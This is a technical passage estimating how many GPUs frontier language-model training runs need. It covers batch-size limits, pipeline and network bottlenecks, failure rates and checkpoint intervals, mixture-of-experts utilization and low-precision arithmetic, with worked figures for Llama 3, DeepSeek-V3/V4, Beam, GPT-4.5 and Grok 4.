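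Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates the minimum time an update takes. It counts two large matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each of which must wait for the previous one. Starting a multiplication on a GPU and exchanging the result takes about 9 microseconds, however finely a lab divides the multiplication. An update therefore takes at least 4 × layers × 9 microseconds. For Llama 3's 126 layers this is 4.5 milliseconds, so 1.2 million updates would take at least an hour and a half (calculated).

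That figure is optimistic. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* counts eight multiplications per layer instead of four and gives a delay of 50 microseconds for each when GPUs in 16 servers have to exchange results. With those figures, the same run would take at least 17 hours (calculated).

No frontier run comes anywhere near either minimum. Long before a lab got there, most of its added chips would be doing nothing useful.

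### The critical batch size

A lab can reduce the number of updates by making the batch larger, but only up to a point, as *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful. But two very large batches give almost the same gradient, so combining them into one update achieves little more than using either alone.

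The improvement in loss from one update is:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

ΔL_max is the improvement in loss from an update with a noise-free gradient. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, roughly the variance of the gradient across single examples divided by the square of the average gradient's size. When the batch size B equals B_noise, an update achieves half of ΔL_max.

Averaged over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of tokens, D, needed to reach a given loss:

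(S / S_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and D_min is the number of tokens needed with a very small batch. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min / S_min. At batch size B, a run needs D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit) tokens and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B) updates. The next table shows both for several batch sizes. Compute rises in proportion to D, because C ≈ 6ND.

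| Batch, relative to B_crit | Updates, relative to S_min (calculated) | Data and compute, relative to the minimum (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose each chip handles a fixed number of tokens per update, so the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size and every update takes the same time. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical batch size requires ten times as many chips and makes the run 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase speeds up the run by only a further factor of 1.8 and multiplies the compute by 5.5.

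McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from image recognition to the game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within a factor of ten. The noise scale also rose during training as the loss fell. Their derivation assumes a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) than the one used to train most language models.

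In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the limit directly on OLMo open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens (calculated). Estimates from the noise scale were too low by several orders of magnitude.

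A lab should therefore start with a small batch and enlarge it during training. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. Meta also enlarged the batch while training Llama 3, and *Seesaw* (2025) lists several other large runs that did the same.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to find what makes the limit grow. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run takes 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, which allows twice the minimum data. The critical batch size grew with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used the 2018 definition and different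 training methods, and found almost the same dependence on data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also concludes that data matters much more than model size.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the law from Zhang and colleagues as:

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 15.6 trillion tokens, this comes to about 36 million tokens, a little over twice Meta's batch. With that batch, a run would take about 515,000 updates instead of 975,000. Meta could have trained in 53% of the time by using 2.3 times as many GPUs and 20% more compute (all calculated). But this estimate extrapolates to hundreds of times more data than Zhang and colleagues used, and the plateau in the OLMo experiments suggests that Meta was already close to the limit.

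Even if the law holds, larger runs need more updates. Ten times the data allows a batch 3.0 times larger, so the number of updates rises 3.4-fold (calculated). A smaller model trained on more data tolerates a larger batch, and each update takes less arithmetic. Bergsma and colleagues found that such models can be the better choice when a lab needs to finish training quickly, even though they take more compute to reach the same loss.

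*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) questions the 2018 trade-off for a now common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run. Under this schedule, larger batches needed more data to reach a high loss but less data to reach a low one, which the 2018 equation does not allow. In the paper's replacement equation, the best batch size rises during training, but a run still needs a minimum number of updates, so the limit on run length remains. The experiments used models of up to 1 billion parameters and batches of up to 7.5 million tokens.

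A better optimizer can shorten a run a little. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, the usual optimizer, and keeps this advantage beyond the critical batch size.

### Dividing the same batch among more chips

If the batch cannot grow, each added chip leaves the others with less arithmetic per update, but data movement does not fall as fast. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but only about 3d² reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data movement to a quarter, which halves the arithmetic per byte moved. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 needs matrices of roughly 900 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy. Connections between GPUs are slower than a GPU's own memory, so work that relies on them must be split into even larger pieces.

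Pipelines can run short of work even sooner. In Meta's layout, each copy of the model is a pipeline of 16 stages, and a sequence can be in only one stage at a time. With fewer than 16 sequences per copy, some stages are always idle. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a formula for idle time that covers this case. The next table applies it to Meta's batch of 2,048 sequences, counting only pipeline idle time.

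| GPUs | Sequences per copy | Time spent working (calculated) | Speed relative to 8,192 GPUs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 32 | 94% | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 32,768 | 8 | 47% | 2.0 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 262,144 | 1 | 6% | 2.1 |

The first doubling of the GPU count works well, giving a speedup close to the 1.86-fold in Meta's own figures. After that, sixteen times as many GPUs would make the run only 12% faster. The simpler formula for idle time, (p − 1)/m, does not hold when there are fewer sequences than stages. For a 42,300-GPU version of the run, it gives an idle time of about 30% of computing time, but the true figure would be nearly 180% (calculated).

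A lab with that many GPUs would change the layout, for example by using fewer stages and dividing each matrix among more GPUs, which then have to exchange more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best layout at each scale. Its main assumptions are:

- The run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter.
- The batch is about 4 million tokens for a run of GPT-3's size and grows as C to the power 1/6.
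- The number of layers grows at almost the same rate as the batch.
- GPUs never fail, and they always compute and communicate at constant speed.

For dense models on H100s, utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (rounded to 10²⁸ in the paper's summary). The threshold for A100s is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed increased more than its memory and network speeds did. Runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP cannot finish within three months at any utilization, because their updates would take longer than that even if each were as short as possible.

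Both limits are far above current runs, but they fall steeply as the run gets shorter. In the paper's simplified formulas, each limit is proportional to the square of the run length. The next table applies this scaling to the H100 results.

| Run length | Utilization starts to fall at (FLOP) | H100s at that point, with U = 0.4 | Infeasible above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6.5 million | 2 × 10³¹ |
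| 30 days | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 million | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 510,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 73,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The number of GPUs in the first row and all figures in the rows below it are calculated. The example run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 200 times smaller than the limit for a three-month run, but almost at the limit for a one-week run.

Past the first limit, adding GPUs still speeds up the run, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times the GPUs would make the run 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast (calculated). Once delays alone determine how long an update takes, adding GPUs does not speed up the run at all.

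The simplified formulas are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, and the assumption about batch size matters most. At Llama 3's compute, the assumed rule gives a batch of 9.4 million tokens (calculated), while Meta used 16 million. According to Epoch AI's article on the paper, the faster growth in batch size found by Zhang and colleagues would move the start of the decline from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A rule with even faster growth, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would move it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

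Improving several parts of the hardware together would help more than improving one alone. Cutting all delays tenfold would raise the H100's threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting every GPU at the speed of the links inside a server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. The GB200 NVL72 rack goes part of the way toward the faster connections by putting 72 GPUs on one fast network, compared with eight in the simulated servers.

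*Data movement limits to frontier model training* was last revised on 13 November 2024, and *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites its limits of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. No one has tested these limits on a cluster of millions of GPUs, but network slowdowns can start at a much smaller scale. On Frontier, an American supercomputer, *X-MoE* (2025) measured how long every GPU in a group took to exchange data with every other. The time was stable from 32 to 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that, probably because a rack holds up to 256 GPUs and larger groups must share the network between racks with other jobs.

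### More chips, more failures

One failed GPU can stop the whole job, so if each GPU fails independently at a constant rate, the time between stops is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly once every 3.1 hours on 16,384 GPUs, or once per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes and one of 400,000 every 8 minutes (all calculated).

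Meta had much more trouble with an earlier model, OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 A100s. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers to find the faulty ones, removed those and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 servers in all. The GPUs were still fast, reaching up to 147 TFLOP/s each, or 47% of the A100's peak (calculated).

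The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites one failure every one to two days on more than 1,000 A100s at Acme, a data center for language-model development. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on the 480 GPUs used for K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters.

| Run or site | GPUs | GPU-hours per stop or failure (calculated) |
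|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14,000 |
| Acme | more than 1,000 | 24,000–48,000 |
| K2 | 480 | about 80,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable because some include only hardware failures. But the failure rate per GPU was no higher on Meta's 16,384 GPUs than at Acme, which supports scaling failures with the number of chips. At OPT-175B's rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every eight minutes (calculated).

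Operators can reduce the failure rate. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that better cooling at Acme significantly reduced one group of failures. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's engineers made the time between failures 3.3 times longer by identifying faulty parts more accurately and keeping them out of the next restart. With that improvement, a 100,000-GPU cluster would stop every 100 minutes instead of every 30 (calculated).

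### How often to save a checkpoint

The best interval between checkpoints balances the work repeated after a stop against the pauses for saving. Let M be the average running time between stops, s the pause for each checkpoint, and c the time between checkpoints. A stop comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of running time lost is:

s / c + c / (2M)

Setting the slope with respect to c to zero gives −s / c² + 1 / (2M) = 0, and so:

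c = √(2sM)

At this interval, the two losses are equal and add up to √(2s / M). Each stop also costs a recovery time, R, before training resumes. The effective training time is then approximately:

(1 − √(2s / M)) × M / (M + R)

The next table uses Llama 3's failure rate with two sets of assumptions. In the slow case, a checkpoint pauses training for 30 seconds and recovery takes five minutes. In the fast case, the pause lasts 3 seconds and recovery takes one minute. All figures in the table are calculated.

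| GPUs | Time between stops | Best checkpoint interval, slow case | Effective training time, slow case | Effective training time, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 90% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 70% | 91% |
| 400,000 | 8 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 38% | 78% |

Going from 100,000 GPUs to 400,000 makes the run 3.4 times as fast in the fast case but only 2.2 times as fast in the slow case. In the slow case, the run's speed peaks somewhere between 500,000 and 700,000 GPUs, depending on whether failures also interrupt recoveries, and adding GPUs beyond the peak would make the run take longer. All these figures are calculated.

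Software has already improved uptime greatly. *HLAT* (2024), which describes a language model trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, reports 77.8% uptime in an initial experimental run without automatic recovery. Uptime rose to 98.8% with software that replaced faulty machines and restarted the job.

ByteDance built a system called ByteRobust for the same purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the usual practice of stopping, diagnosing the fault and resuming, which can take from several hours to days. ByteRobust instead monitors a job's processes while the job runs, to detect faults and recover quickly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 97% effective training time for ByteDance's three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, which shows that frequent failures need not waste much time at that scale.

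Results can be worse in other kinds of training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) tested ByteRobust on reinforcement learning with 128 GPUs, with a fault deliberately introduced every ten steps. Restarts took up 20% of total time with ByteRobust, compared with less than 5% with the paper's own system. The failure rate was intentionally extreme, and the paper was promoting a competing design.

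Epoch AI regards failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit on scaling, but the engineering gets harder as clusters grow. At Llama 3's failure rate, ByteDance's 9,600 GPUs would have stopped about every five hours. To keep effective training time at 97%, the run could have lost at most nine and a half minutes per stop, including pauses for checkpoints. That limit would fall to 55 seconds on 100,000 GPUs and 14 seconds on 400,000 (all calculated).

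## 2024 to 2026: sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

Llama 3 405B was a dense model, and Meta trained it in BF16. The largest open models since then have been mixtures of experts, as GPT-4 reportedly was, and some developers have trained them mostly in FP8 or NVFP4. Both changes save GPU time, but they make the formula G = C / (P × U × T) easier to misuse. A sparse model needs much less compute than a dense model of the same size, but its GPU utilization is lower. A format with fewer bits raises the peak throughput, so the same run has a lower utilization when measured against that peak.

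### Active and total parameters

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. V4-Pro, the larger model in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 384 of these experts in each layer. Each token passes through six of them and one shared expert, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active. As with GPT-4, only the active parameters count towards C, and using the total would overstate C by a factor of 33 (calculated).

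The attention term matters more in a sparse model because 6ND counts only the active parameters, and adding experts doesn't change the attention term. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes a model with 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 33 billion active parameters out of 688 billion. With standard attention and sequences of 4,096 tokens, a model of this shape would need 11% more compute than 6ND. If all 688 billion parameters were active, it would need 0.5% more (both calculated).

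### Why sparse models have a lower MFU

The inactive parameters still take up memory. Training also stores a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each parameter. At an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters needs 8.1 TB, which would fill 101 GPUs with 80 GB each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, which does about the same arithmetic per token, would fit on six (all calculated). Developers therefore spread the experts over many GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. The GPUs then have to send each token to its experts and collect the results in every layer.

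*DeepSeek-V4* gives a simple condition for hiding this traffic behind useful work. Let h be the model's width and d the inner width of an expert. Each expert has three matrices of h × d numbers, so processing a token takes 6hd FLOP in the forward pass. The GPUs send h numbers to the expert at one byte each and get h numbers back at two bytes each, or 3h bytes in all. The work available per byte is:

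6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

The last figure is for V4-Pro, where d is 3,072. If a GPU's peak speed divided by the speed of its network link is no more than 6,144, computing takes at least as long as sending the data, and good software can do both at once. An H100 needs a link of 161 GB/s to meet this condition in BF16 and 322 GB/s in FP8. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 needs 814 GB/s in FP8 (all calculated). Lower precision therefore makes it harder to overlap a sparse model's network traffic with computing, because a faster format shortens the computing time.

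Each expert also processes only a few tokens at a time. If 4,096 tokens reach a V4-Pro layer together, each of the 384 experts gets 64 of them on average (calculated), and GPUs multiply such small matrices inefficiently. Larger batches help, and DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's global batch to 94.4 million tokens, about six times the batch Meta used for Llama 3.

Some experts get far more work than the average. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average load in a model with 512 experts per layer. In a typical layer, the ratio stayed at around 1.2. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, it rose from 4.8 to about 12 by the time the model had trained on 12 trillion tokens. Other GPUs can sit idle until the GPU that holds such an overloaded expert finishes. To balance the load, DeepSeek slightly lowers an overloaded expert's score after each update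 and raises the scores of experts with too little work.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough information to calculate the utilization of a sparse model trained in FP8. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, using 2.664 million GPU-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between GPUs but the same peak FP8 throughput.

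C = 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

T = 2.664 × 10⁶ / 2,048 = 1,301 hours, or 54 days

U = 3.29 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 35% of the BF16 peak

Against the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, U is 17%.

Measured against peak BF16 throughput, DeepSeek-V3's utilization matches the 34.5% for Llama 3 405B, which took 11.5 times as much compute and 11.6 times as many GPU-hours (calculated). But DeepSeek-V3 used FP8, a faster format, so its GPUs ran much further below their peak speed. The gain from FP8 roughly made up for the losses from sparsity.

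Those losses would have been far greater without special software. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, connected at 50 GB/s, and found that communication took about as long as computation. Doing one after the other would have made the run up to twice as long. Its engineers wrote a pipeline schedule that processes one portion of text forward and another backward at the same time, so the GPUs can compute for one while communicating for the other. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Communication still occupied 20 of each GPU's processing blocks, or 15% if the H800 has 132 like the H100 (calculated).

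The 35% may be slightly too high for the whole run. DeepSeek reports a speed of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek therefore seems to have calculated the total from a measured speed, so it might leave out some stoppages. DeepSeek writes that pre-training took less than two months. If it took 60 days, U was 31% (calculated). But 6ND leaves out attention, and including it would raise the figure.

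The often-quoted total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour, includes 119,000 hours for lengthening the sequences and 5,000 for post-training. It excludes earlier research and experiments.

### Which peak is the utilization a share of?

Pairing DeepSeek-V3's 35% with the FP8 peak would give 1,024 H800s for the 54-day run, half the number DeepSeek used.

Neither the BF16 peak nor the FP8 peak describes the run exactly, because developers who train in FP8 use it for only part of the arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the router, the embeddings and the final output step in higher precision. If a share f of the operations runs in FP8 and the rest in BF16, the highest possible speed is:

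P_mixed = 1 / (f / P_FP8 + (1 − f) / P_BF16)

If 90% of the operations ran in FP8, an H800 could reach 1,799 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek-V3's utilization would be 19% (both calculated). Few developers publish the FP8 share, but a planner can do without it by using the product P × U, which is the useful speed of each GPU. That speed was 343 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 and 341 TFLOP/s for Llama 3 405B (both calculated).

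The gap between peak and real speed is wider in 4-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell GPU's dense 4-bit peak is about 10 PFLOP/s, four times its BF16 peak. But *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports that NVFP4 made training only about 20% faster than BF16. With that speedup, a run at 40% of the BF16 peak would reach 48% of it, which is 12% of the 4-bit peak (calculated).

The gain can be this small because NVFP4 speeds up only some of the matrix multiplications. If those become four times faster and nothing else changes, a 20% overall speedup means those multiplications took up 22% of the original time (calculated). Larger models spend more of their time on large multiplications and should gain more. Dory's developers also switched back to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of the 6 trillion scheduled tokens, which would reduce the speedup for the whole schedule to 14% (calculated).

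Storing parameters in 4 bits does not necessarily raise a chip's peak throughput. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in a 4-bit format but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, and current chips do that no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future hardware could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

Low precision could also raise C if the model learned less from each token, but the evidence so far suggests that this effect is small. In DeepSeek's trials on two smaller models, FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with BF16. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, keeping the last 16 of its 108 layers and several other parts in higher precision. At three points during the run, NVIDIA trained a copy entirely in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and the average difference in loss stayed below 0.4%.

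### What the 2026 reports disclose

The next table compares DeepSeek-V3 with six models from 2026 reports and Kimi K3. Kimi (2026), the brand of the Chinese developer Moonshot, announced K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete hardware figures for the model of the same name, a much smaller one from an Italian company. All values of C and U are calculated using 6ND and the BF16 peak, and a dash marks a missing value.

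| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | C (FLOP) | Chips | GPU-hours | Run length | U, BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B / 671B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800 | 2.66 million | 54 days | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B / 284B | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | — | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3 | — / 2.8T | — | — | — | — | — | — |
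| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B / 550B | 20T | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | GB200, number — | — | — | — |
| Beam | 23.4B / 501.3B | 23.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6,144 B300 | 3.2 million | 21.9 days | 13% |
| A.X K2 | 33B / 688B | 8.2T | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 512 B200 | 0.86 million (planned) | 70 days (planned) | 23% (planned) |
| EngGPT2 | 3B / 16B | 2.5T | 4.5 × 10²² | up to 512 A100 | 0.235 million | 23 days | 17% |

**DeepSeek-V4.** Training V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3. At V3's speed per GPU, the run would have needed 7.9 million H800-hours, or about 6,000 H800s for 54 days (calculated). The true speed may have been quite different, since DeepSeek changed the attention step, the optimizer and the way it spreads experts over GPUs. The run was also less stable than V3's. When the loss suddenly rose, the software rolled training back a short way and switched to a safer routing method, which made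 training about 20% slower, then later returned to normal routing.

**Kimi K3.** A model's total size is not enough to estimate C. Among the other large models in the table, between 3% and 10% of the parameters are active. That range would give K3 between 86 and 280 billion active parameters (calculated), so C would be uncertain by a factor of more than three even if the number of tokens were known.

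**Nemotron 3 Ultra.** NVIDIA names GB200s only for the stage that trained the model to handle long documents. In its model card, NVIDIA (2026) gives the model's dates as December 2025 to April 2026. If pre-training fell within those five months and each GPU did 500 TFLOP/s of useful work, NVIDIA needed at least 1,000 GPUs (calculated).

The run also lost training time to two failures. To speed up communication, the engineers had combined some gradients in BF16 instead of a 32-bit format. At around 8 trillion tokens the loss began to climb, and they had to return to an earlier checkpoint and restore the 32-bit method. The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens, and they never determined why. They went back to 15 trillion, started lowering the learning rate early and cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The second failure alone wasted about a trillion tokens of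 training, or 5% of the final C (calculated).

**Beam.** Beam's average MFU of 18%, or 21% in steady running, must be measured against the BF16 peak. If a B300 has the same BF16 peak as a B200, 2,250 TFLOP/s, and the 21.9 days cover all of pre-training, then 18% of that peak at the run's 77% goodput gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ from 6ND. The FP8 peak would give 7.2 × 10²⁴, more than twice the 6ND figure (all calculated).

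Each B300 averaged 287 TFLOP/s of useful work over the whole run, less than each of DeepSeek's H800s, although the B300's peak is more than twice as high (calculated).

Beam's reinforcement learning also used more GPU-hours than its pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks on 10,500 GB300 GPUs, or about 7.1 million GPU-hours, 2.2 times as many as pre-training (calculated).

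SK Telecom used the formula in reverse for **A.X K2**. It started from about 70 days on 512 B200s, estimated the compute this would supply, and designed the model to fit. It had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data but only enough compute to train on about half, so it picked the most useful ones. The 23% in the table is the utilization at which the run would match the plan exactly, and the real run may have been faster or slower.

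**EngGPT2.** Ciarfaglia and colleagues report an average MFU of 21% and a peak of 31%, both as shares of 312 TFLOP/s. The table's 17% is lower because it uses 6ND with rounded parameter and token counts, while they estimated 5.5 × 10²² FLOP from the hardware. MFU fell to 14% when they lengthened the sequences and to 8% in a later stage on 64 GPUs. In post-training it was well below 10%, because the model spent much of that stage generating text one token at a time.

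### Choosing a design by hardware time

When sparsity affects both C and U, the design with the lowest C may not need the fewest GPUs. Researchers at Amazon examined this trade-off in a paper that combines a scaling law with a model of GPU performance. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, compare designs by the hardware compute each one uses up:

hardware compute = C / (MFU × share of time spent training)

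This equals G × P × T, the total FLOP the accelerators could perform at peak speed during the run. Suppose one design needs 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at an MFU of 15%, and another reaches the same loss with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 25%. If stoppages take the same share of both runs, the first design needs 28% more GPU time, even though it does less arithmetic (calculated).

Sarkar and colleagues fitted their scaling law to sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters. They define sparsity as the share of parameters that are inactive for any one token. For a fixed C, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose, up to 98.5%, the highest value they considered. A lab that considered only C would therefore choose the sparsest model it could.

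They then replaced the fixed C with a fixed amount of hardware, four servers of B200s for five days. Above 96% sparsity, the servers could not deliver the 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP the original plan required. With eight GPUs per server, that is 10.6% of their peak BF16 output (calculated), so utilization for these designs must have been below 10.6%. The best design on this hardware was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design.

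Maximizing utilization would also be a mistake. In a search over designs for a B200 cluster, the design with the lowest predicted loss did not have the highest utilization. A less sparse model can keep the GPUs busier but learn less from each operation.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested the method in real training runs, on models with up to 250 billion total parameters. Ranking the designs by hardware compute reversed the order they had found when ranking by C, as the method had predicted. These models are much smaller than V4-Pro, and the 96% limit applies to one small cluster and one time limit. DeepSeek-V3, Beam and A.X K2 are all about 95% sparse, and V4-Pro is 97% sparse (calculated), so developers with larger clusters and better communication software may be able to exceed 96%.

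### A planning figure for new chips

For a sparse model on Blackwell GPUs, 20% of the BF16 peak is a reasonable first assumption for U. It lies between A.X K2's plan and Beam's result, the only two examples here with enough figures for this generation of chips. DeepSeek-V3 reached 35% on an older chip, using communication software its engineers had written for that chip. A lab should assume 35% only after reaching it in a test at close to full scale.

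The table applies these figures to the example of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, using the Blackwell GPU in a GB200. All the numbers are calculated.

| Basis | U, BF16 peak | Same speed as a share of the FP8 peak | Useful TFLOP/s per GPU | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's utilization | 35% | 17.5% | 875 | 13,200 |
| A.X K2's plan | 23% | 11.5% | 575 | 20,100 |
| Suggested first assumption | 20% | 10% | 500 | 23,100 |
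| Beam's whole run | 13% | 6.5% | 325 | 35,600 |

At the 40% utilization common for dense models, the estimate would be 11,600 GPUs, half as many as at the suggested 20%. The same correction applies to GPT-4, which was reportedly also sparse. Repeating its run in 95 days would take about 5,100 Blackwell GPUs at 20% utilization, compared with 2,600 at 40% (calculated).

A performance model can narrow the range of likely MFU before a lab has the chips. Sarkar and colleagues' performance model predicted MFU with an average error below 15% in each set of tests, on AI models with up to 18 billion active parameters. If the true MFU is 17%, which is 15% below a prediction of 20%, the example run needs 27,200 GPUs instead of 23,100 (calculated).

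## 2025 and 2026: sizing runs on about 100,000 accelerators

Developers have disclosed far less about the largest recent runs than Meta did about Llama 3. The formula G = C / (P × U × T) still works when one or two of its terms are missing, but it gives only a range, whose width depends on how tightly other evidence constrains the missing terms.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without giving its training compute. Epoch AI found more evidence about the cluster's size and the run's length than about the total FLOP, so it estimated size and length and multiplied them. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

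The table combines the ends of both ranges. It assumes a whole-run utilization of 35% of the H100's BF16 peak, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B. The last two columns are calculated.

| H100s | Days | GPU-hours | Training compute at U = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 86 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40,000 | 165 | 158 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 90 | 216 million | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
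| 100,000 | 165 | 396 million | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The first and last rows each combine an unlikely cluster size with an unlikely run length, so each row is less likely than either value alone. If cluster size and run length are independent and lognormally distributed, the 10th to 90th percentile range for compute is 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The median is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times GPT-4's estimated compute (all calculated). Utilization adds further uncertainty, because each change of five percentage points changes compute by a seventh.

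OpenAI's engineers have confirmed that the run was a large step up, without giving the number of chips. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained the model on precisely the same stack as GPT-4.

The public figure for xAI's Grok 4 is total training compute, which Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch lists it as the largest known training run. At 35% of the H100's BF16 peak, the run would take 401 million GPU-hours, which could be 100,000 H100s for 167 days or 200,000 for 84 (calculated). If xAI spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, the GPU-hours would be higher.

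### GPT-6 Astra: a number of chips but no run length

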